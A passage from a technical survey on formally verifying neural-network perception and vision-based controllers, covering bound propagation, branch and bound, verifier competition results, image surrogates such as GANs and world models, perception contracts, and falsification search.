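Both the encoding and the triangle need $l$ and $u$ for every unit, so the verifier must bound the inner layers before the output. The quickest way is to pass intervals through the network. In the example, the first unit's output is at most 1.5 and the second's is at least 0, so $f$ is at most 1.5. This bound is poor because it combines values from different inputs. The first unit reaches 1.5 only at $x=1$, where the second returns 1.

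Linear bound propagation avoids some of this loss by tracking how each unit depends on the input. It places every unstable unit between two straight lines. Starting at the output, it replaces each unit with its upper line where its weight is positive and with its lower line where its weight is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only the input is left. The result is a linear function of the input whose maximum over a range of inputs is easy to compute.

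The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line can be any line $y=\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the choice matters. In the example, it leads to

$$f(x)\le 0.75+(0.75-\alpha)\,x$$

whose maximum is $0.75+|0.75-\alpha|$. The table compares the methods on the full range from −1 to 1:

| Method | Bound on the maximum of $f$ | Proves $f\le 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.5 | no |
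| Linear bounds, $\alpha=0$ | 1.5 | no |
| Linear bounds, $\alpha=1$ | 1.0 | no |
| Linear bounds, $\alpha=0.75$ | 0.75 | no |
| Triangle with a linear programme | 0.75 | no |
| Triangle after one split at $x=0$ | 0.5 | yes |

The best slope gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation, but finding it doesn't require solving a linear programme. α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in the 2026 competition, uses this idea. Ladner and colleagues describe how it tunes the slopes by gradient ascent and runs the whole computation on a graphics processor.

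### Branch and bound

When a bound is inconclusive, the verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. In the example, it splits the range at $x=0$. On the left half, the second unit is always off and the first unit's input is now at most 0.5, so the first unit's upper edge is $0.5(x+1)$, which is at most 0.5. On the right half, both units are always on, and $f$ is exactly 0.5. So $f$ is below 0.6 on both halves, which proves the property.

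Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier proves the property once it has proved it on every part, and refutes it as soon as it finds a real counterexample in any part. A badly chosen split wastes time. If the verifier had split at $x=0.5$, the bound on the left part would still have been 0.67, and the verifier would have had to split that part again.

The split at $x=0$ divides the input range and also fixes the second unit as inactive on one side and active on the other. In a larger network, dividing the input and fixing a unit are different strategies. Dividing the input works well when there are only a few inputs, but not for an image, where halving the range of one pixel among thousands changes almost nothing. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on unstable units. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, divides the inputs for small problems and splits on units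 for larger ReLU networks.

### From certified distances to a system-level guarantee

A certified distance for one image becomes useful for the tracker when it replaces the attack cost in the search over paths. For detection $i$, let $\pi_i$ be the attack cost and $c_i$ the certified distance, so that the true cost of hiding it lies between the two. If the costs of hiding several detections add up, then

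$$\min_{\text{failing paths}}\ \sum_{\text{hidden } i} c_i \ \le\ \text{minimum failure cost}\ \le\ \min_{\text{failing paths}}\ \sum_{\text{hidden } i} \pi_i$$

Suppose that every certified distance were 40% of the corresponding attack cost (an invented figure). All the sums would shrink by the same factor, so track 11 would still have the lowest, and the minimum failure cost would lie between 2.72 and 6.81. The tracker would be provably robust for a budget of 2.5, but its robustness for a budget of 5 would remain undecided.

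In practice the ratio would differ between detections, so the analyst has to minimise over all failing paths again instead of rescaling the cost of track 11. If the certified distances on track 16 were only 20% of its attack cost of 11.65, its lower bound would be 2.33. The guarantee would then drop to that value, even though track 16's attack cost is far above the lowest known.

The two bounds also show where more computing time would help. For a budget of 4 and a uniform ratio of 40%, track 11 is the only failing path with a lower bound under the budget, and the next lowest is 4.66. The analyst could therefore spend all the remaining time on the detections that track 11 hides. If tighter bounds raised its total above 4, the tracker would pass.

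The lower bound is only valid under some conditions:

- The tree of paths must include every choice that the verifier hasn't ruled out. If an attack algorithm failed to hide a detection, a better one might succeed, so the analyst can't drop that branch.
- The sum is a lower bound only if no change to a pixel counts towards hiding two detections. Where two windows overlap, the analyst can use the larger of the two certified distances instead of the sum, because a change that hides both vehicles must be at least that large.
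- The certificate must use the same measure as the budget. Many verification problems limit the largest change to any single pixel. A certified distance in that measure also holds for the Euclidean measure, because no pixel can change by more than the Euclidean size of the whole change, but it may be far too low.

### How far current verifiers reach

Verifiers have improved enough to make this approach realistic for networks of moderate size. The annual VNN-COMP runs competing tools on the same problems, using cloud machines of equal cost. A tool solves a problem if it proves the property or finds a valid counterexample within the time limit. The competition grew from 8 teams and 16 main problem sets in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 11 teams and 24 main sets a year later.

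In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637. These totals are somewhat inflated because 1,080 of the problems concern tiny text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Excluding those, α,β-CROWN solved 91%.

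The results for image networks vary much more. The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five of the problem sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |
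| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet sets leave out images that a basic verifier could already handle, so the tool would probably do better on a random sample. The VGG-16 result is less impressive than the network's size suggests, because some of the problems allow changes to only one pixel. In another set, α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 problems about a moving camera, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. No tool proved robustness for any traffic sign.

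ACT's result on the transformer problems looks too good. ACT finished tenth, yet it reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. The set's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a tool that wrongly reports "robust" would rarely lose points on it. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other sets.

The first network in Huang and colleagues' tracker takes 1,764 values as input, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR image, so it is within the range of these tools, at least by input size. A scene needs a certified distance only for each detection an adversary might hide, so a few minutes per detection would be acceptable.

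### Tightness, time and accuracy

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. In the table above, the tool solved every problem for a network with 138 million parameters but failed on more than a third of those for transformers with under 80,000. The number of unstable units and how tightly the verifier can bound the other operations matter more. For example, one set in the competition pairs each original network with a rewritten version that computes exactly the same function but in which stable units have become unstable, which makes the same property harder to prove. A larger perturbation has a similar effect because it widens the range of every unit's input.

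Bounds that take little compute are often sufficient, but their success rate can drop sharply on harder problems. The baseline tool, SuperSimple, runs an attack and then computes linear bounds with tuned slopes, without splitting. It solved 149 of 150 problems about malware classifiers. On a set of small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units and five inputs, it proved only 54 of the 139 properties that hold. The top-ranked branch-and-bound tools proved all 139.

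Instead of improving the verifier, a designer can train the network so that simple bounds are tight. Such certified training typically computes interval bounds during training and penalises the network when they allow a wrong answer. Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers that were state of the art in this respect. The limit on the perturbation is the number of brightness levels, out of 255, by which every pixel may change. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no allowed change alters the answer. The last column adds the images on which the tool ran out of time after 1,000 seconds:

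| Images and perturbation limit | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 30.2% |
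| TinyImageNet, 1 level | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 32.4% |

Training for 8 levels instead of 2 lowers accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by about 26 percentage points. The comparison doesn't include an ordinarily trained network, but ordinary classifiers have exceeded 90% on CIFAR-10 for years. The lower accuracy is a drawback for a tracker, because a less accurate detector misses more vehicles even when nobody attacks it.

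The first two rows also show that the larger network is harder to verify. The wide network is more accurate than the standard one and may well be more robust, but its certified accuracy is almost 6 points lower because the verifier times out more than twice as often.

Designers also give up accuracy when they restrict the architecture. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation. According to Akinwande and colleagues, this helps verification because layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation that depends on the input, and verifiers bound that division loosely. The two transformers classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

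### Matching the output specification to the next component

A verifier can also fail because the analyst asks for more than the system needs. In the parked-car example, the filter can absorb a single reading off by up to 11.2 pixels, so an analyst who required every reading to be within the 5-pixel tolerance would reject networks that are good enough. But if the error can repeat at every step, 5 pixels is the right requirement.

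The competition includes an object detector with the similarly modest requirement that at least one of its boxes still show the right object. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases. This guarantee would suit a component that only uses the object's presence. A Kalman filter also uses the object's position, so it would need a bound on that too.

The benefit can be large when the next component combines several outputs. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies a network that locates 23 keypoints on a parked aeroplane, such as points on the wings and tail. A second program then uses all 23 positions to compute the aeroplane's orientation and its distance from the camera. The error that matters is the one in this pose, and it depends on all the keypoint errors together. Some errors offset each other, and one large error may have little effect on the pose if the rest are small.

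Their earlier method gave each keypoint its own permitted range. These ranges must be narrow enough that even the worst combination of errors gives an acceptable pose. The new method uses a joint specification, a set of linear inequalities on all the keypoint errors together. Luo and Liu illustrate the difference with two keypoints on a grid of three by three pixels, where the sum of the four horizontal and vertical errors must lie between −1 and 1. Of the 81 possible pairs of positions, 30 meet this requirement. The separate ranges in their example allow only 3, and no choice of separate ranges allows more than 4.

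The network produces a heatmap for each keypoint and places the keypoint at the brightest pixel. The verifier computes a set that contains all the heatmaps the network could produce under the allowed perturbations. A mixed-integer programme then searches this set for heatmaps whose brightest pixels break the joint specification. If it finds none, the network is robust. If it finds some, the verifier returns "unknown", because the set also contains heatmaps that the network can't produce.

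The full programme has a binary variable for every pixel of every heatmap, about 94,000 in total. Most pixels can never be the brightest, and removing their variables leaves an average of 53 when the perturbation affects only the background.

Luo and Liu tested the method on photographs with people or vehicles pasted in. The table shows the share of images they could verify with one object placed beside the aeroplane. They tightened the limit on the position error in proportion to the limit on rotation. The testing column gives the share for which 100 random samples revealed no failure:

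| Permitted rotation error | Testing | Joint specification | Separate ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 5° | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 2° | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 1° | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

The network is the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the specification and how the verifier checks it. At 5°, almost every image is provably safe, but the separate ranges would suggest that nothing can be guaranteed. The gap to the testing column at 1° is probably mostly because the computed heatmap set is loose, although 100 random samples can also miss failures.

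The joint check isn't always faster. With one object in the background, it takes an average of 12 seconds at 10°, where the separate ranges take 8, and 9 seconds at 1°, where they take 26. Objects that cover part of the aeroplane make verification much harder. With four of them at 10°, the joint check verifies 52% of the images and takes almost four minutes per image, while the separate ranges verify 31% and take about one minute.

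The guarantee covers less than the description of the perturbations suggests. The verified set consists of all blends of the original photograph with up to four altered ones, so it can include a half-transparent person at one particular spot but not the same person a metre further to the left. Luo and Liu derive the joint specification from a linear approximation of how keypoint errors affect the pose. The proof therefore covers the keypoints, and extends to the pose only as far as that approximation is accurate.

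## Modelling what the camera sees while the system moves

The certified distances for the tracker apply to changes in recorded images. That is enough for the tracker, because the aircraft films the same scene whatever the filter estimates. But when the network steers the vehicle that carries the camera, each action changes the next image. If a taxiing aircraft turns a little too far left, the next frame shows the taxiway from a position that may not appear in any recording, and a proof about small pixel changes to recorded frames doesn't cover that new frame.

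### The loop with images in it

Written out in stages, and without the disturbance of the motion, one step of the model of Akinwande and colleagues is

$$o_k = h(s_k,\xi_k), \qquad a_k = u(o_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = s_k + \big(F(s_k)+B\,a_k\big)\,\delta$$

Here $o_k$ is the image and $a_k$ the action, and the camera takes the next image from the state $s_{k+1}$ that this action leads to. The outside conditions $\xi_k$, such as lighting and weather, enter only through the first equation, so they can affect the motion only by changing how the network $u$ responds. For a car that has to stop in front of an obstacle, the worst-violation form of the check is

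$$\min_{s_0,\ \xi_0,\dots,\xi_{T-1}}\ \min_k\ d_k \quad \text{subject to the three equations at every step}$$

where $d_k$ is the distance to the obstacle at step $k$, up to the step at which the car stops. The car is safe if the minimum is above 0.

The camera $h$ is hard to model because nobody can write down a formula for every image it might take on a road. The analyst can replace it with a perception surrogate $g(s,z)$, a model that generates an image from the state $s$ and latent variables $z$, which represent what the state doesn't determine. Or the analyst can leave out the images and only bound the error in the network's reading.

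Much of the work uses the same two benchmarks. In the taxiing benchmark, an aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and has to stay within 10 metres of the centreline. Its state is its distance from the centreline and its heading. A network estimates both from a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle once a second. In the emergency-braking benchmark, the state is the distance to a stationary obstacle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second. The controller receives an image of 32 by 32 pixels and the true speed, and sends 20 braking commands a second. The car slows by 2.53 m/s² without braking and by 7.93 m/s² with full braking.

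| Description of the images | What it covers | What the verifier must bound | What a proof refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | Recorded images, with a limit on the change to each pixel | The network | Those images only |
| Geometric model | All views of known shapes as they move | The drawing of each pixel and the network | Scenes that match the geometry |
| Generative adversarial network | Images generated from the state and random numbers | The generator and the network | The generated images |
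| Deterministic world model | One image per state | The generator and the network | One set of outside conditions |
| World model with physical latents | One image per state and condition | The generator and the network | Generated images for a stated range of conditions |
| Limits on the perception error | Every reading within the limits | The controller and the motion | Any camera and network that respect the limits |
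| Error probabilities | How often each wrong reading occurs in a data set | A Markov chain | Conditions like those in the data set |

### Pixel changes and camera geometry

Limiting how much each pixel can change describes sensor noise well but movement poorly. When the edge of a white line moves across a black pixel, that pixel changes by up to 255 brightness levels, whereas the certified classifiers described earlier allow changes of 1 to 8. Raising the limit to 255 would allow every possible image, so nothing could be proved.

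In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) start from the moving objects instead. They divide the scene into separate objects and specify how each one moves with the state. In Acrobot, a standard test problem with two linked arms, the first arm rotates about a fixed point, while the second rotates and travels with the end of the first. The tool DeepG then bounds each pixel's brightness between two linear functions of the angles and positions. The method blends the objects into one image and propagates the bounds through the network and the equations of motion.

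Estornell and colleagues tested this method on a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and Acrobot, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. It produces useful bounds on the state for several steps. Bounding one set of images at the largest size takes 4 seconds for the pendulum and 26 seconds for Acrobot. Larger images tend to give looser bounds, but this may be due to the controllers rather than the images, because each image size had its own separately trained controller.

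The advantage of this approach over learned surrogates is that its bounds contain every image the stated geometry can produce. However, somebody has to supply that geometry, which is easy for a simulated arm on a plain background and much harder for a street with trees, shadows and other traffic.

### Generated images

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the taxiing aircraft's camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one network learns to generate images that a second network, trained alongside it, cannot easily distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes the aircraft's state and two random numbers as input. Joined to the controller, it forms a single network that maps four numbers to a steering angle, so methods for low-dimensional controllers apply. They proved that the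 aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states, for all images the generator can produce.

The random numbers are the weak point of this guarantee. The proof covers every value from −0.8 to 0.8, but nobody knows which weather or lighting those values correspond to. The random numbers also widen the set of images the verifier has to check.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, use a world model that generates exactly one image for each state. They compared it with a GAN on a braking system and three simple control problems, using the same starting boxes and verifier. With the world model, the range of possible temporal-logic margins was 1.9 to 69 times narrower, and the average squared pixel error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower.

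Part of this advantage comes from the choice of problem. Geng and colleagues define the real camera as also producing one image per state, so there was no variation for the GAN's random numbers to represent. On a road where the light changes, a deterministic model would cover only one lighting condition.

Similar pixels don't guarantee similar driving, so their training method gives more weight to pixels that affect the controller and penalises generated images that lead to a different action from the real ones. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, leaving out the penalty slightly improved the images, but the simulated paths then differed from the real ones by 3.05% of the state range, compared with 0.07% with the penalty. If the penalty is very large, the images get worse while the actions stay accurate, and the surrogate fits one particular controller instead of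 the camera.

### How the bounds loosen over time

A verifier follows a whole set of states through the loop. Each bound adds some states that the system can't reach, and they become part of the starting set for the next step. The small car from the earlier examples shows how this error builds up. Suppose its camera reports the position $x$ exactly, the steering subtracts half of it, and the car starts anywhere between −1 and 1. The table shows how far from the centre each analysis allows the car to be:

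| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Separate bounds for position and steering | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.38 | 5.06 |
| Joint bound, one step at a time, rounded to cells | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Joint bound, two steps at a time, rounded to cells | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the verifier bounds the steering between −0.5 and 0.5 and adds this range to the position. The result therefore includes a car at position 1 steering further outwards, although the real controller would steer it back. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) call this one-step error in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, and reduce it by computing the next state directly as a function of the current one.

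The last two rows include rounding. Many methods divide the state space into cells and round every result outwards to whole cells, so that they can reuse the analysis of each cell. The cells in this example are 0.4 wide, with edges at 0.2, 0.6 and 1 on either side of the centre. A range of ±0.6 shrinks to ±0.3 after one step, but rounding returns it to ±0.6, so the bound never improves. If the range is rounded only after two steps, it shrinks to ±0.15 and rounds to ±0.2. Cai and colleagues call the rounding loss multi-step error and reduce it by joining copies of the surrogate, controller and motion into one larger network that covers several steps.

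On the taxiing benchmark, the set of states the aircraft might still occupy eventually stops changing. With the earlier method, it then contains 661 of the 16,384 cells. Computing the next state directly reduces this to 383 cells, and joining two steps reduces it to 240.

Rounding matters even more for the braking car, because it moves very little in a twentieth of a second. A car in the cell farthest from the obstacle, with speeds of up to 0.3 metres per second, stops within three steps and about 3 centimetres even without braking. But after one step, the range of its possible distances extends slightly into the next cell, and rounding raises its top speed back to 0.3. Repeating this moves the possible states one cell closer at each step until they reach the obstacle. Analysing one step at a time therefore proved none of the 10,000 cells safe. Analysing two steps at a time proved 384 safe,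 and analysing three proved 2,669 safe.

Each additional step enlarges the network, with new latent variables for each image. Cai and colleagues found it impractical to go beyond three steps, which left 3,868 cells unresolved. They also tried issuing braking commands less often, so that the car moves farther between commands. At 10 commands a second, the unresolved share fell from 38.7% to 7.4%, and at 5 it fell to 3.5%. The slower controllers are slightly less safe, with simulated collisions affecting 1.7% and 4.4% more cells than before, respectively, but the method can prove many more of their starting states safe.

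Splitting the starting set into smaller cells also tightens the bounds, but each cell needs its own analysis. Geng and colleagues estimate that, for their deterministic world models, the generator and controller cause 67% to 78% of the looseness on average, and the equations of motion cause the rest. The generator and controller's share rises with the size of the starting box, from 36–62% for the smallest boxes to 83–96% for the largest.

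They therefore split an inconclusive cell along the variable that most changes the controller's actions in later simulated steps. In the pole-balancing problem, a single image doesn't show the cart's speed, and the speed hardly affects the requirement on the pole's angle. But it does change the later images, so splitting along it helps. Within the same time limit, this rule left 8.2% of the starting set unresolved, while halving every variable left 21.9%. On a braking problem with four variables, more than half of the starting set remained unresolved even with the new rule.

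### Latent variables with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues keep the variation in the images but give it a physical meaning. Their stochastic world model takes as input the state and a short list of measurable conditions. For colour braking images, the only condition is the sun's height, between 0° and 90°. The state determines the shapes in the scene. The sun's height rescales and shifts whole layers of the image, which mostly changes the scene's appearance. A proof then covers a stated range of sun heights.

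This model was trained on 150 simulated drives, each with a fixed sun height, but during verification the height may change freely at every step. The proof therefore also covers impossible runs in which the sun jumps from the horizon to overhead in a twentieth of a second. The proof remains valid, but including these runs makes verification harder than it needs to be. Keeping the height constant would mean treating it as another state variable and dividing its range into cells as well.

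Their procedure applies several methods to each cell of the braking grid, in this order:

1. Falsification simulates 5,000 random combinations of starting state and latent values. If one leads to a collision and a more precise calculation confirms it, the whole cell counts as falsified.
2. Forward analysis bounds the car's distance and speed step by step for up to 11.9 seconds. The cell is verified if the car must have stopped before it could have reached the obstacle. If the bounds are too loose, the procedure tunes them and splits the cell into smaller ones.
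3. Symbolic analysis joins several steps, as in the work of Cai and colleagues, and so keeps the connections between them.
4. Backward analysis starts from the collision states and works out where a car would have to be to reach them. If the forward bounds at some intermediate step don't overlap with those states, the car is safe.

Backward analysis helps because the forward bounds then need to stay tight for only part of the run. For example, suppose the forward bounds place the car at least 5 metres away, moving no faster than 4 metres per second, after three seconds. It would stop within about 3.3 metres even without braking, so no later image can cause a collision.

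Akinwande and colleagues applied the procedure to the greyscale benchmark with the GAN of Cai and colleagues, and to the colour version with their own world model:

| Cells | Greyscale, GAN | Colour, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsified | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Verified by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Verified after tuning and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Verified by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Verified by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
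| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

No greyscale cell remains unresolved, but more than a third of the cells contain a starting state that leads to a collision. The network could not have prevented most of these collisions, because from about 32% of the state space the car would hit the obstacle even with full braking from the first moment. At 20 metres per second, for instance, it needs almost 26 metres to stop. A falsified cell can also contain safe states, because a single collision is enough to falsify the whole cell.

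The cells that the earlier method had left open took about 1,030 GPU-hours on an Nvidia H100, and the 2,669 cells it had already proved took less than 10. The earlier method took 374 GPU-hours on unspecified hardware for the whole benchmark, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

The colour run is unfinished. Of the 1,825 unresolved cells, the procedure has failed on only three and hasn't analysed the other 1,822, which may be harder than the cells it has already analysed. On the greyscale version, the first 80% of the cells took 160 GPU-hours and the last 20% took 880. Akinwande and colleagues expect the full colour version to follow the same pattern and take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

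Akinwande and colleagues' abstract says the colour version had no previous verification results, but this is true only at 20 commands a second. At 10 commands a second, Cai and colleagues had left just 7.8% of the cells unresolved, using a colour GAN and a controller with an attention layer, the main component of transformers. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the attention layer with a convolutional network, so they solved a faster loop with a simpler network.

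It is also unclear why symbolic analysis contributed so little. All of the earlier method's progress on the greyscale benchmark came from joining several steps, yet here doing so decided only three cells. Backward analysis can decide every cell that the earlier method proved, so the two methods probably overlap.

### Limits on the perception error

An analyst can avoid generating images by working out how accurate the reading has to be. If the small car's camera misreads the position by $e$ metres and the steering subtracts half the reading, the error acts like a gust of $-0.5\,e$. A car that starts at the centre fails only if gusts reach 0.571, so with any camera and any network, it stays within its limit at step 3 as long as every reading is off by less than 1.14 metres.

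A perception contract is a limit of this kind, and it can depend on the state and the surroundings. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes it as a model that contains all the outputs of the perception system for at least part of the environment. Given such a contract, a verifier can prove, without analysing the network, that a car stays in its lane. The proof is rigorous, but it assumes that the real network satisfies the contract, which researchers check only by testing the network on data.

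*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the idea to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through gates. An algorithm adjusts the contract to fit both the data and the safety requirement. It finds a set of states and conditions in which landing is safe, and can also reveal dangerous conditions such as a low sun. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) works in reverse, estimating from each reading how wrong that reading may be. The controller can then allow for the error while the system is running.

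Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute the least demanding condition automatically. They divide the taxiing aircraft's position and heading into three ranges each and let the network report any of the nine combinations at any time. An algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states and removes every report that could lead there. The result is the weakest assumption, which permits exactly the sequences of reports that keep the aircraft safe.

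This condition can be much looser than requiring accuracy. When the aircraft is on the right side of the taxiway and heading further right, three of the nine possible reports are safe, including two wrong ones, because all three make the controller turn left. Engineers can use such conditions as requirements when they train and test a network.

The assumption can also serve as a runtime monitor that checks the network's reports for a forbidden sequence. The monitor has no access to the true position, so it must reject some harmless sequences. With measured error rates, the probability that the network eventually violates the assumption approaches 1 as the run gets longer, so the system needs a safe response to the alarm, just as the redesigned tracker did. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove in advance that the real network and camera meet the assumption.

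### Error probabilities in place of limits

A strict limit on the error doesn't help if the network occasionally makes large mistakes. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts how often each wrong reading occurs. The frequencies come from running Boeing's TaxiNet network on a set of test images for every state of a taxiing aircraft. Together with the controller and the aircraft's motion, they form a Markov chain whose size doesn't depend on the size of the network.

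They build a separate chain for each lighting condition, because TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly on 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. A scenario is a stretch of time under one condition, here 20 steps. Analysing a scenario once gives the probability $b_i$ of failing from each starting state $i$. The worst case over uncertain starting states is then a linear programme:

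$$\max_x\ \sum_i x_i\,b_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i=1,\quad x_i\ge 0,\quad \text{and any limits on the starting probabilities } x_i$$

The paper's small example has two starting states with failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and neither may have a starting probability above 0.7. The worst choice gives the first state 0.7 and the second 0.3, so the overall failure probability is 0.17. The paper gives 0.15, which is too low.

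Suppose the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%. Over two bright scenarios, the worst-case probability of leaving the safe region is 3%. This rises to 32% if the second scenario is dark, and to 55% if both are. A single chain built from all the images gives 31%, which is about ten times too high when both scenarios are bright and far too low when both are dark.

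When the order of the scenarios is unknown, the analyst can look for a limit on the starting probabilities that, among runs that haven't failed, still holds at the end of every scenario. If each scenario then fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, any sequence of $k$ scenarios fails with probability at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. With $\epsilon = 0.17$, the corrected value from the small example, the bound for three scenarios is 0.43. The bound is valid but loose, and it approaches 1 as $k$ grows.

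The Markov chain also assumes that the network's errors are independent from one step to the next. Real errors tend to persist, because glare that spoils one image usually spoils the next. As the parked-car example showed, repeated errors do more harm than a single one, so the actual risk could be higher than the calculated worst case.

### Faithful surrogates and verifiable ones

A surrogate has to resemble the camera for the proof to be useful, and it has to be simple enough for the verifier to bound. Akinwande and colleagues compared images from each surrogate with test frames. Pixel error is the root mean square difference on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and structural similarity is 1 for identical images:

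| Benchmark | Surrogate | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Simplified GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
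| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

On the braking benchmark, the world models produce more accurate images than the GANs with far fewer parameters, so accuracy and simplicity don't always conflict. The taxiing comparison is more convincing, because the simplified GAN had the advantage of being trained on the test frames. On the braking benchmark, the colour world model received the sun's height for each frame, while the GANs used the middle of their latent range. The GANs' training images are also unpublished and may have looked different.

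The only fully resolved braking benchmark uses the greyscale GAN, which has the lowest structural similarity in the table, so the proof covers images that have lost much of the structure of the road. The colour GAN is no more realistic, and its verification problem didn't fit in an H100's memory. The colour world model is much closer to the test frames, but those frames come from a single simulated town, and the sun's height is the only condition that varies. Rain, fog or a dirty lens would each need another latent variable, which would enlarge the set of images the verifier has to bound.

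The same conflict affects the controller. Akinwande and colleagues tested three networks that estimate the distance from the colour images, allowing about 10 GPU-hours for each. The convolutional network had an average error of 38 centimetres, and the procedure verified 120 cells. An attention network of similar size was equally accurate, but the procedure verified only 55 cells. The original attention network, which is much larger, had an average error of 17 centimetres, but the procedure verified only 10 cells.

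## Searching for failures when no proof can be computed

Resolving the greyscale braking benchmark took more than a thousand GPU-hours. A complete driving system, with several cameras, a tracker and a planner, is far more complex, and its only model may be a simulator with no equations for a verifier to process. The analyst then has to rely on falsification, which can find failures but can't rule them out.

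### The falsification loop

Most falsification tools repeat four steps:

1. Propose a disturbance within the budget.
2. Simulate the system with that disturbance.
3. Compute the temporal-logic margin of the resulting path, which is negative if the path violates the requirement.
4. Stop if the margin is negative. Otherwise, use the margins so far to choose the next proposal.

The small car shows how much the choice of proposals matters. Suppose each of its three gusts can be anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The car reaches 1 only if all three are close to 0.6, which is true of one combination in 10,368. Uniform sampling needs about 10,000 simulations on average to find a failure, while a search that follows the slope needs five. The search runs the car once without wind and once with each gust slightly raised. These four runs show that every gust pushes the car towards the limit, so the fifth sets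 all three to 0.6 and brings the car to 1.05. If the simulator also computes derivatives, the search finds the failure on the second run.

In the example of the two parked cars, following the slope works less well than uniform sampling. The adversary can shift two readings by up to 20 pixels each. Starting with both readings at 105, a search that follows the slope raises them to 120, where the estimate is 13.9 pixels off, and stops there without finding a failure. With the first reading at 120, the second has to drop below 87.8 for the tracker to jump to the neighbouring car, and the slope does not indicate this jump. Uniform sampling finds a pair of readings that causes the jump about once in 46 attempts.

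### Ways to choose the next disturbance

| Method | What it needs | Cost | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Only whether each run failed | One simulation per proposal | Failures that occupy a tiny share of the disturbances |
| Evolutionary search | A score that ranks the runs | One simulation per proposal, often hundreds in total | Flat scores, and local minima if the search narrows too early |
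| Bayesian optimisation | A fairly smooth score and few variables | One simulation per proposal, plus fitting a statistical model | Jumps in the score, and problems with many variables |
| Gradients | A simulator and network that a program can differentiate | A few times the cost of a simulation, for the slopes in all variables | Flat scores, local minima and jumps |

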